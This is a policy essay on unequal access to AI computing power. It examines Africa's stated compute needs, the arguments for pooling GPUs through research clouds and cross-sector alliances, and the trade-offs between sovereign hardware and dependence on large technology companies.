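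Distance is one reason to rent less cloud computing, though not the main one. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of how long a signal takes to reach Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and return. The median was 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa, compared with 12 to 15 from Europe and North America. That delay can spoil a spoken conversation, but it makes no practical difference to a training run that lasts a week.

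Cloud computing is also harder to pay for in sub-Saharan Africa. Cloud companies generally want an internationally accepted bank card, and only about 4 per cent of people in the region had a credit card in 2021. Many pay by mobile phone instead, which the large cloud companies barely support. Prices are in dollars, so a GPU-hour costs more in local money when Nigeria's naira or Ghana's cedi loses value. A start-up that has budgeted for six months of training may then be able to afford only four.

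Slow connections also hinder anyone with a lot of data to move. Qhala, a Kenyan company building a language model for African languages, rents computing power outside Africa. Its staff do most of their work in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist in Córdoba, Argentina, runs one of his country's more advanced AI clusters from a converted university room full of ageing chips. He told the New York Times that his best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get GPUs. Argentina had a cloud region with V100s in October 2023, when the first census placed it in the Compute South, but that is of limited use to a department that cannot pay to rent them.

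The census also misses small local suppliers. In September 2025 Qhala and two partners opened a computing centre in Nairobi that offers free processing and storage, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*. Kenya would still count as part of the desert, because none of the nine cloud companies in the census runs the centre.

### How much computing Africa says it needs

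Most statements about the gap between countries describe the supply of computing power. Shikoh Gitau, Qhala's founder, has tried to measure demand, and she presented the results in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026). According to her "compute demand index", Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research and has 5 per cent of that. She complained that governments and donors talk about needing GPUs without saying how many.

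Her number is easier to picture as chips running day and night for a year:

2,500,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 285 GPUs

125,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 14 GPUs

So the stated need of Africa, a continent of some 1.5 billion people, is for less computing power than Harvard bought for its own researchers, which was 384 H100s. If the GPUs were H100s, 2.5 million GPU-hours would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters about three times, a real gain for African universities. The chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could supply the same number of GPU-hours in less than an hour and a half.

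Planned supply is already far larger. According to Gitau, Cassava, an African technology company, is installing 2,000 GPUs. Running constantly, they would provide 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, seven times the stated need. *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller, 2025) puts Cassava's eventual total at 12,000 GPUs, or 42 times the need. Yet Cassava told the New York Times that it expected to meet only 10 to 20 per cent of the region's demand for AI. If 2,000 GPUs met that share, total demand would be 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs, at least 35 times what Gitau's index implies.

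Part of the answer must lie in how Gitau's team built the index. She said that Nigeria ranks first because it has 110 million internet users and does well in online commerce and financial services, so the ranking evidently draws on the size of each country's digital economy. A separate index scores whether a country has the electricity, staff and institutions to run a computing centre. Internet users and online sales don't translate directly into GPU-hours, so the result depends heavily on how the team converted them. It also depends on whether they assumed old or new GPUs.

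The figure for existing supply looks doubtful. It probably comes from a different 5 per cent, reported in *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024). That paper analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for people who work on AI. About 1 per cent had GPUs at work and 4 per cent could pay for them in the cloud. The remaining 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with tight limits. That 5 per cent is a share of people, so it doesn't measure what share of the required hours is available.

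Tsado and Lee's own numbers also suggest a higher supply. They write that most of the 4 per cent could afford about two hours a day on an A100. If all 440 of these people did so, they would use about 320,000 GPU-hours a year, more than double the 125,000 that Gitau gave for the whole continent. That total covers members of only one network and doesn't count anyone with a GPU at work.

Estimates of the number of chips located in Africa are higher still. A speaker quoted in THISDAY's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026) put the continent's share of global AI compute at roughly 0.2 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been delivered worldwide by the end of 2025, so Africa's share would be about 40,000, more than three times what Cassava plans to install. That seems high, but even a tenth of it would be hundreds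 of times more than 14 GPUs. Both numbers can be roughly right only if African researchers lack access to almost all the chips on their continent. The chips in South Africa's commercial data centres mainly serve businesses that can pay.

The demand figure is low partly because it covers training and research but not the everyday running of AI services. If 2.5 million GPU-hours were shared among Nigeria's 110 million internet users alone, each would get about 80 seconds of one GPU a year. Companies like Cassava are building for customers who want to run chatbots, translate speech or check loan applications all day, so their forecasts should be many times higher than an estimate for researchers.

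The index may also reflect what people do now, which depends on the computing power they can get. Someone with a laptop plans a project that fits on a laptop, and doesn't report an unmet need for a thousand GPU-hours. Tsado and Miller cite a very similar figure, 7 million hours of unmet demand over three years, and describe it as a sign of latent demand that the lack of infrastructure is holding back. Cassava says at least 3,000 start-ups have expressed interest in its machines. Dividing 2.5 million hours among them would give each about 16 hours a week on one GPU and leave nothing for universities.

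Gitau's own examples suggest that she expects much more growth than her headline number implies. In the same talk, she said that Burundi might need 50 megawatts of GPUs. At 1.4 megawatts per thousand H100s, that would power about 36,000 of them, more than 100 times her figure for all of Africa. She was probably just illustrating scale, but the example shows how easily estimates in GPU-hours and in megawatts can imply very different amounts of computing power.

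Suppliers also have reasons to plan for more capacity than people currently need. McKinsey's *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics* forecasts that Africa will have 1.5 to 2.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, while 285 H100s would need about 0.4 megawatts. Most of that capacity would do ordinary computing. Outside South Africa, only about a third of built capacity is fully in use, according to Techeconomy, a Nigerian news site, because operators build for demand 10 or 20 years ahead. A company's building plans are therefore weak evidence of what people need today, though empty space for ordinary servers doesn't prove that GPUs would stand idle.

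The index is most useful as an estimate of the minimum computing power a research programme needs. Renting 2.5 million GPU-hours a year would cost $5 million at $2 per hour, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025. Gitau said that the United Nations Development Programme and Italy had talked of donating 1.5 million hours, which would cover more than half of one year's need. A government deciding how large a data centre to build needs an estimate that also includes inference and states which chip it assumes.

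## The case for pooling computing across sectors

The main argument for cross-sector alliances is that sharing an expensive machine costs less than everyone owning one and using it only occasionally. That is fairly easy to check, but supporters also make claims about who benefits from research and what each sector can contribute, which are harder to measure.

### The campaign for a research cloud

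The best-known campaign began at Stanford in 2019. Its institute for human-centred AI persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 leading American universities to sign a letter to the president and Congress in support of a task force to plan a "National Research Cloud". The institute held the letter back when the pandemic began, and its co-directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, made the case themselves in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020).

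Etchemendy and Li pointed out that federal money for university research had helped to produce the laser, gene sequencing, the internet and GPS, and that AI itself had grown out of such research. But Google had just used nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train one chatbot, Meena, more than any academic group could pay for a single project. The research cloud would offer affordable computing, expert help and secure access to government data, such as Medicare records and weather observations. *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supported the idea on the grounds that universities take long-term risks that corporate laboratories avoid.

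In December 2020, Congress passed an act creating the National AI Research Resource Task Force, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource*. A Stanford team then published a detailed design, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). The task force published the official plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in 2023. HPCwire, a trade publication, reported that the plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

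Stanford had a lot to gain, since universities would use the research cloud. According to the 2021 design's disclosures, the university lobbied for the act, Li sat on the task force, and the institute received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government might pay some of those companies to run part of the research cloud.

### Buying together

Computing for AI comes in large units. If a model needs the memory of 64 GPUs, a laboratory that can afford only one can't do a sixty-fourth of the work. The building, cooling and staff also cost much the same whether ten research groups use the cluster or fifty.

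*Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure*, published in July 2026 by the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), bases its argument largely on these fixed costs. CASC has more than 110 member institutions, including many American universities and computing centres. It points out that a university working alone must find the money for the next generation of hardware or go without. In a regional consortium, a member can keep its access through a bad year even if it can't raise its contribution. The consortium can also negotiate better prices and earlier delivery, and stagger its purchases so that someone in the region always has recent chips.

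CASC is more concerned about losing people than about ageing machines. A university can recover from delaying a hardware purchase by a year, but specialists who leave when budgets are tight often don't return. Few universities can afford an expert in every part of AI computing, but several might be able to if they shared the expense.

CASC concedes that sharing computing slows decisions and requires members to settle awkward questions, such as who is liable for a data breach at a shared site. CASC gives no estimate of the savings, and its members would receive much of the money it asks governments to spend.

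### Who benefits and who pays

The argument for public money goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who held in 1962 that markets invest too little in knowledge. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies his reasoning to AI. When price alone decides who gets computing power, most of it goes to uses with a predictable return. Basic science, public health and education get less, because much of their benefit reaches people who never paid for it. Exploratory research is at a particular disadvantage, because nobody can tell in advance what its results will be worth.

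Outside scrutiny of AI has the same problem. If a university team discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, users benefit but don't pay the team. The chatbot's developer has some reason to fund safety tests, but less reason to fund ones that might embarrass it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that researchers without large-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best models.

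The size of the public benefit is uncertain. Stanford's 2021 design quotes the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who found it hard to get an average return below $4 per dollar spent on innovation and thought the true figure might be nearer $20. Their average covers all kinds of innovation, so it is weak evidence about the return on more GPUs.

Arrow's argument also justifies a subsidy without an alliance, such as government money for each laboratory to rent chips. The case for pooling therefore depends on both the public benefit, which is a reason for taxpayers to contribute, and the fixed costs, which are a reason to spend the money on shared computing.

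Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, wants to apply the idea worldwide. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, he proposed a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. Gavi combines many countries' orders. This gives manufacturers a larger, steadier market and lowers prices. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Steibel described three working groups: one to raise and account for the money, one to decide what to buy and one to distribute what was bought. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, said at the same session that suppliers build where demand is already high, so the market won't close the gap without help.

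A compute alliance would have much less bargaining power than Gavi, which by Steibel's account buys more than a third of the world's vaccines each year. Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's research needs comes to only about 285 GPUs running all year. NVIDIA has customers who buy hundreds of thousands of chips, so it would have little reason to cut prices for an order that small. A further difficulty, raised at the forum by Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI, is that everyone needs more chips, including OpenAI. Chipmakers already have every reason to expand, even without the kind of large orders that can persuade vaccine manufacturers to do so. An alliance might get its members served sooner, though mostly by delaying other buyers.

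### What each partner brings

Governments can commit large sums for years and open public data to researchers, and they answer to voters for who gets access. Companies have chips and engineers who know how to run them. Universities bring research questions and students, and they publish what they find. Foundations can act quickly and don't need a financial return.

New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities, the state and foundations, combines most of these. The state is investing $275 million, according to the Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025), but the permanent computing centre won't be ready until the end of 2027. A gift from the Simons Foundation paid for a smaller first machine. This let researchers start in autumn 2024, six months after the state budget, according to the governor's office's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire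 AI* (2024).

Lau-Schindewolf compared this division of labour to Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project. Technology companies build and operate the sites, the Japanese investor SoftBank arranges the finance, and governments deal with the politics. Stargate's partners expect to make money, but a research alliance earns little, so it lasts only as long as each partner has its own reason to stay.

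The intended users also need a reason to take part. Jason Slater, of the UN's industrial development agency, told the forum about a consortium, including Italy, Ethiopia and Google, that designed an AI project to help Ethiopian coffee growers comply with a European rule on deforestation. The farmers' association disliked the project at first, because the rule affected only about 2 per cent of their land. The growers became interested once they could see how compliance might help them sell more coffee.

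### Twenty laboratories and one cluster

A simple calculation shows how much sharing can save. Suppose that each of 20 laboratories needs 64 GPUs for 5 per cent of the time, at random and independently of the others. If each buys its own, they need 1,280 GPUs, which stand idle 95 per cent of the time. On average only one laboratory is active at any moment. A shared pool of 192 GPUs can serve three at once, and the binomial distribution gives the probability that no more than three want it:

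P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) = 0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060 ≈ 0.98

where P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k laboratories out of 20.

So the pool meets all demand about 98 per cent of the time with 15 per cent of the chips. Laboratories would notice shortages more often than this figure suggests, because it includes long periods when nobody wants the machine. When a laboratory does need its 64 GPUs, there is a 93 per cent chance that no more than two others want theirs.

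The result depends on the laboratories being busy at different times, and AI researchers often aren't. They submit papers to the same few conferences and run their last experiments in the same weeks. Suppose that each laboratory still needs its GPUs for 5 per cent of the year, but half of that need falls in the five weeks or so before the main deadlines:

| | Demand spread at random | Half of demand in five weeks |
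|---|---|---|
| Share of the year when 192 GPUs meet all demand | 98% | 92% |
| The same share during the deadline weeks | 98% | 23% |
| Chance that a laboratory needing 64 GPUs meets no shortage | 93% | 55% |
| GPUs required to meet all demand 98% of the time in the deadline weeks | 192 | 576 |

A shared pool of 576 GPUs is still less than half the 1,280 that the 20 laboratories would need without sharing. Sharing would save nothing if all the laboratories needed their GPUs on the same days.

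There is some evidence of such peaks. In *A Green(er) World for A.I*, Zhao, Frey and colleagues (2023) compared the energy use of a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the dates of AI conferences. Energy use rose steeply from early 2021, before many closely spaced deadlines. It rose much more than in the same months of 2020, when temperatures were similar. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two years of data from one cluster can't establish the cause.

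An alliance can reduce peaks in demand by bringing in users who are busy at different times. On one shared cluster at Princeton, chemists and chemical engineers reserved 61 per cent of the GPU time and computer scientists only 5 per cent. Hospitals, banks and public agencies have their own busy periods, which is an argument for pooling across sectors and not just among computer science departments. But *DICOMPUTE* (2026) lists what a university and a hospital would have to settle before the university could lend its spare machines, including who maintains them, who responds to security incidents and how to enforce the rules for sharing.

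The calculation also assumes that a laboratory releases its GPUs the moment it finishes and that the next user can start at once, but real clusters fall well short of this. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured activity on the Princeton cluster's 319 GPUs ten times a second for ten days in 2024. On average the GPUs used 29 per cent of their computing capacity, yet the median job that needed several GPUs waited two days to start. The scheduling software gives each job whole GPUs for a fixed period, but half of the jobs used less than 5 per cent of a GPU's processors. Only about a fifth of users' time requests were within a factor of two of the time the job actually took.

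*The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) predicts that machines assigned to individual academics will also average below 30 per cent utilisation. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because common monitoring tools count a GPU as fully busy even when a job uses only one of its 108 processors. Still, they suggest that housing chips together achieves little without better rules for sharing them.

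Fixed quotas are one reason computing power goes unused. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a university cluster of 219 GPUs divided among 12 groups, each with a monthly quota. Jobs had to wait when their group reached its quota, even while other groups' GPUs stood idle, and average utilisation was about 20 per cent. The paper's software lets a group borrow unused quota and takes it back when the owner needs it. It also predicts how long jobs will run and places compatible jobs on the same GPU. In simulations, these measures together raised utilisation to 71 per cent and cut average waiting time by 46 per cent compared with the best existing alternative.

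Utilisation also determines whether a pool is cheaper than renting, since a commercial cloud is a pool with far more customers. At the roughly $59,000 per GPU that Texas A&M is paying, separate clusters for the 20 laboratories would cost $75 million and the pool of 192 GPUs $11 million. Over five years, the pool would cost $2.3 million a year before electricity and staff. The laboratories together need about 560,000 GPU-hours a year, which they could rent for $1.1 million at $2 an hour, provided that a cloud company had 64 linked GPUs free when they wanted them. To cost less than $2 per GPU-hour, the pool would have to be busy at least two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third in the example. Students' projects and other work that can wait could fill the gap.

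### Five ways to build an alliance

Designs for an alliance differ in who pays, who decides on access and what happens when a partner leaves. Published plans cover leaving in much less detail than joining. CASC's framework, for example, recommends rules for resolving conflicts but has no terms for a member's departure. The last column of the table is therefore inferred mostly from who owns what.

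| Design | Who pays | Who allocates | If a partner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated credits | Companies | The donor, or a panel it accepts | Credits stop, and users have to pay or move |
| Federated machines | Each institution, for its own | Each owner, through a shared portal or committee | Its machines go, and the others remain |
| Jointly owned cluster | Members, government and foundations | A board or committee | The cluster stays, and the others cover the running costs |
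| Subsidised rental | Government or foundations, sometimes with a fee from users | A public agency or research council | Users can change cloud company, but need a new funder if the subsidy ends |
| Pooled fund | Several donors, often with a share from recipients | A board advised by independent reviewers | Reserves pay for existing grants while the fund looks for money |

Donated credits are the quickest to arrange because the chips are already running. They also leave users most exposed if one partner changes its mind, which is a major argument for public ownership. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) recommends that shared programmes use more than one operator and require software that can move between them. Even then, moving takes staff time, so a donor's promise to give a year's notice of any change would help a small laboratory considerably.

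In a federation, members keep their own machines and share part of the capacity. CASC cites Oklahoma's OneOCII network as an example and warns that making different systems work together can be hard. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the European Union's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, as a layered version, with national centres inside a Union-level body. Under the American plan, users would reach a mix of public resources through one portal. The researchers who use the machines do not govern them under either EuroHPC or the American plan.

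The University of South Carolina mixes individual and shared ownership on its Hyperion cluster. According to *Hyperion* (2026), researchers buy hardware and get subsidised space for it in the data centre. In return, everyone else at the university can use the machines for free when their owners don't need them. The subsidy gives owners a reason to join, but other users may lose access just before a deadline, when the owners want their machines back.

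A jointly owned cluster is best for large training runs because all the chips are in one place, but it needs the most money at the start and the clearest rules about ownership. The state will own Empire AI's permanent centre and the consortium will operate it, according to SUNY (2025), the state university system whose land the centre stands on. A university that left would presumably have no claim on the building. Empire AI's *Governance* page lists directors from several member universities, while the Simons Foundation, which paid for the first machine, has only an observer.

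Stanford's 2021 design proposed subsidising cloud computing for nearly all American academics who lead research. They would get a basic amount without a full application, and only those who needed more would apply for a grant. This would save a lot of paperwork, and the government could start by renting from existing cloud companies while it tested a public cluster.

A pooled fund holds money instead of machines, so it can pay for whichever of the other designs suits a country. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) compared nine global funds for health, climate and technology. They recommend that no donor hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, that donors renew their pledges every three to five years, and that the fund keep a year's spending in reserve. They call these principles hypotheses because nobody has yet tested them on AI.

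A limit on a donor's votes doesn't limit how much the fund depends on that donor's money. If five donors each give a fifth of the budget and one leaves, a reserve equal to one year's budget can cover the loss for five years. If a donor giving 60 per cent leaves, the same reserve lasts 20 months. A compute fund would also need a cap on contributions or a larger reserve.

ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, the draft behind Steibel's proposal, borrows two more ideas from Gavi. Recipient countries would pay a rising share of the cost as they grew richer, which gives them a planned exit from support. The alliance might also raise money early by selling "compute bonds", backed by long-term pledges from governments and companies. Bonds suit chips less well than vaccines, because a vaccine may protect a child for decades, while a GPU is old after five years. If the bonds ran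 longer than that, donors would still be paying for machines that nobody uses any more.

### Which aims need frontier scale

The American task force's $2.6 billion was meant to last six years. Anthropic spent that much on computing in about 24 days of the third quarter of 2026. Critics can fairly say that no pool of this size will match a leading developer's computing power, but many of the proposals' aims don't depend on that.

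If the example's 192 GPUs were H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a month. That is enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on almost five trillion tokens, which would suit research on how training works or a model for a group of related languages. A single laboratory's 64 GPUs have over five terabytes of memory, several times what is needed to adjust every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers could also use them to examine the inner workings of open-weight models, predict the properties of molecules or teach a class. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments to put more of their AI money into smaller models for fields such as health and justice, partly because general-purpose models fit many public services poorly.

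Only some scrutiny of leading models needs frontier-scale computing. Testing how a chatbot answers medical questions takes very few chips, and studying its internal workings depends first on getting its parameters. But checking a company's account of how it trained the model may mean repeating the training, which needs frontier-scale computing, as does building a rival to the best general-purpose models.

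Even a rival model may be more affordable than the spending figures suggest. A frontier-sized training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million in rented H100s. The task force's budget averages $433 million a year, enough for three such runs, or perhaps one with the experiments that come before it. But spending the budget this way would leave little for other researchers and nothing for serving the model to millions of users.

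Some proposals would therefore pool the resources of several countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments to build clusters too expensive for academic groups. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models together. Bioni and colleagues propose that the G7 countries start with a shared cluster for public-interest research, so that governments gain experience and trust before they attempt a frontier model.

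## The case for owning the hardware and against relying on large companies

Members of an alliance usually depend on computing power that someone else controls. Many governments object to this and want sovereign compute, meaning compute that a state can control because of its location, its owner or the origin of its chips. According to a transcript in Digital Watch, Saurabh Garg, an Indian official who chaired an international working group on access to AI, told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that most countries want "agency" in AI as well as access to it. Some scholars and campaigners also object, because they think partnerships with large technology companies make universities and poorer countries more dependent on those companies. Some of these critics are just as suspicious of national data centres, which the same companies often supply.

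In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to a later Fortune report (2026). By then, politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands were calling access to leading models "critical infrastructure", Tom's Hardware reported.

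Because the order applied to models rather than chips, a government with its own GPUs would have lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else, since Anthropic keeps the parameters. But it could have switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines. The episode is therefore a good argument for having a backup model and somewhere to run it, and a weaker one for building a large national data centre.

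### Location, ownership and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the 2025 update of the cloud census, divide control over compute into three levels. They ask how much AI compute stands on a country's territory, which nationality the companies that own the data centres have, and which nationality the companies that supply the chips have. A country can do well on one level and badly on the others, as Malaysia does:

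| Level | Malaysia's position | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Amazon and Alibaba both have data centres in the country | Malaysian law applies to the sites, but so may foreign law |
| Ownership | The owners of those centres are American and Chinese | An owner may change its terms or obey an order from its own government |
| Chips | Probably mostly NVIDIA's, as in the census as a whole | The United States can restrict sales of replacements |

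Malaysia invited both companies on purpose. Haakon Huynh, a researcher at the Norwegian think tank Langsikt, explains in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that if either superpower threatens to cut Malaysia off, the country can turn to the other. Huynh (2026) adds that American and Chinese officials have each pressed Malaysia to choose a side, and that it has refused. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins make a similar argument about cloud computing in general in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, where they argue that countries between two rival networks have choices they would not have if one power ran the only network.

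That choice is worth less if a customer can't move its software and data from Amazon's systems to Alibaba's. A country may also give up the choice as part of a deal. According to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), the United Arab Emirates got access to advanced American computing by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China.

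Few countries do much better than Malaysia on ownership. If sovereignty requires domestic companies to run data centres on domestic soil, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify, according to the Oxford paper as quoted by ITPro. Small local clouds, which the census leaves out, might add a few more. Almost no country has full control over chips. NVIDIA counts as an American supplier, but factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of its chips.

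### Whose law applies

A government can claim authority over a data centre under two main principles of international law. The territorial principle allows it to regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. An Amazon data centre in Malaysia is therefore subject to Malaysian law because of its location and to American law because of its owner.

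The US CLOUD Act requires American providers to disclose data they control, wherever they store it. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work, including abroad. Moving data to a domestic server does not remove this exposure if an American or Chinese company owns the server.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common the problem is, using public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these tended to be large and accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment rose to 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5 per cent of the total investment, probably an underestimate because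 China publishes little about its computing.

The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the investment. If those projects resemble the others, American companies operate about 75 per cent of the total (48 ÷ 64). But the search may have turned up more foreign partners than a random sample would, because it began by asking an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss two years of heavy building.

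Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a legal claim gives a government control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries. Encryption can also limit that control, because a customer that keeps its own keys can make stored data unreadable to the cloud company, and therefore to a government that orders the company to hand it over. Data is harder to protect while a chip is working on it, though specialised "confidential computing" hardware can do so. But encryption can't keep a service running after the owner turns it off.

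### How an alliance creates dependence

Most academic AI researchers have no cloud budget, so they can't continue at the commercial price when donated credits run out. A laboratory that uses 50,000 donated GPU-hours a year would need $100,000 a year to replace them at $2 an hour. Its students may be halfway through projects that depend on the computing when the credits end.

Software makes leaving a cloud company harder, because a team that uses the company's tools to store data, schedule jobs and serve models has to replace them when it moves. Changing chips is also expensive. Moving from NVIDIA's chips to AMD's or Intel's can involve extensive rewriting of code, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026). Free credits therefore have some of the effect of a free trial, whether or not the donor intends it.

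The donor may also change the terms. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, criticise governments for replacing software they own with subscriptions. A company that can repair a subscribed product remotely can also switch it off remotely if it dislikes something the customer does. The recipient of a gift may have only a promise, without the contract that a paying customer could enforce.

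Public money can end up with the companies whose dominance the alliance was meant to reduce. In 2021 two New York research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, warned the American task force on the proposed National AI Research Resource that the resource would probably rely on infrastructure licensed from large technology companies, and would strengthen those companies' position in AI research. Stanford's design treated rented clouds as a first step, but they would be temporary only if researchers could still move their work to a public cluster once it was ready.

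Buying the hardware instead of renting it sends the money to a different company. Texas A&M is paying $59,000 per GPU, so if NVIDIA's chips cost $30,000 each, about half of the budget goes to NVIDIA. But a public owner, unlike a renter, still has a working machine when the contract ends.

Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that promotes AI for public purposes, compared "AI diffusion" to trickle-down economics at the New Delhi meeting, according to Digital Watch's summary. By AI diffusion he meant the belief that technology concentrated in a few places will in time benefit everyone else. He argued that institutions have to spread access deliberately. The comparison is more convincing for control of AI than for use of it. A chatbot can spread to a new country in a day, but that doesn't let its users inspect, retrain or keep it. But Dhar also questioned whether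 poorer countries should put computing ahead of basic needs such as electricity.

### Sovereignty for sale

Technology companies now sell products to meet the demand for independence. Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the main ones from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Local telecoms companies often run NVIDIA's "AI factories", which are ready-made data centres with chips, networking and software. By June 2026 the researchers had found such projects in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam. Sales for sovereign AI reportedly bring NVIDIA about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

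| Product | What the buyer gains | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's AI factories | A local data centre, often with a local operator | NVIDIA's chips and software |
| American-run clouds with extra controls | Local storage and processing, and sometimes the buyer's own encryption keys | The American owner is still subject to American law |
| Clouds that a local company runs on Google's or Microsoft's technology | Better protection from foreign demands for data | The American company's technology |
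| Disconnected clouds for defence and other sensitive work | Better protection from a remote shutdown | The supplier's technology; possible hidden weaknesses |
| OpenAI for Countries | Versions of OpenAI's models for local needs, and sometimes local data centres | The buyer can't inspect or retrain the models independently |

The legal details of a "sovereign" cloud matter more than the label. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, a cloud that runs on Google's technology, so the operator is French. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from the rest of Amazon's network and employs only EU residents, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives less protection from American law than the French arrangement. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services.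 The promise has some value, but it implies that such an order is possible.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often shift dependence rather than remove it. Many keep public records in the country, and some have given local developers their first access to GPUs. But the buyer still relies on a company that may change its plans. OpenAI, for example, shelved its Stargate project in Britain, which had been part of the country's hopes for sovereign AI. Buying from a smaller supplier doesn't fully remove the dependence on large companies either. Sovereign Australia AI plans a model trained on Australian data but uses NVIDIA's chips.

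The survey relies mostly on companies' announcements and does not test how hard it would be for customers to leave. Stanford's institute has received money from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. These ties make the researchers' criticism of the products more believable, but they are a reason for more caution about the advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers. People without such ties give the same advice, however.

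### The comparison with oil

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare these deals with the concessions that American and British oil companies obtained in the Middle East in the twentieth century. A concession gave a foreign company exclusive rights to the oil in an area. The host country was formally sovereign over the land, but the company controlled much of what happened there. Oil-producing states later took control of the industry, a change that Western governments saw as a threat to their own independence.

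The paper uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside interference, and recognition by other states. A company can sell a product that serves one of these and damages another. For example, a local data centre may keep data inside the border while giving a foreign supplier a say in how the country develops AI. Yew and colleagues recommend that governments measure how much technical knowledge such deals transfer and trace what happens to their data.

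The researchers acknowledge a major difference between the two industries, which is that oil companies came for something the host country had, while AI companies offer something it lacks. But they argue that AI companies may also take something valuable, such as text and speech in languages that are scarce online. This risk is plausible, but its size depends on what each contract allows the supplier to do with the data.

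The comparison with oil is weakest as an argument for national ownership. An oilfield could produce for decades after a state took it over, and the state could sell the oil to many buyers. But a state that takes over a computing cluster must replace the chips, which are old after five years, by buying from the same few suppliers.

### What owning the hardware costs

Owning the hardware still means relying on a long foreign supply chain. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that American companies design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Export controls on NVIDIA's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, even though the country meant to own it. Japan, France and others are supporting or developing their own chips, which takes years and a great deal of money.

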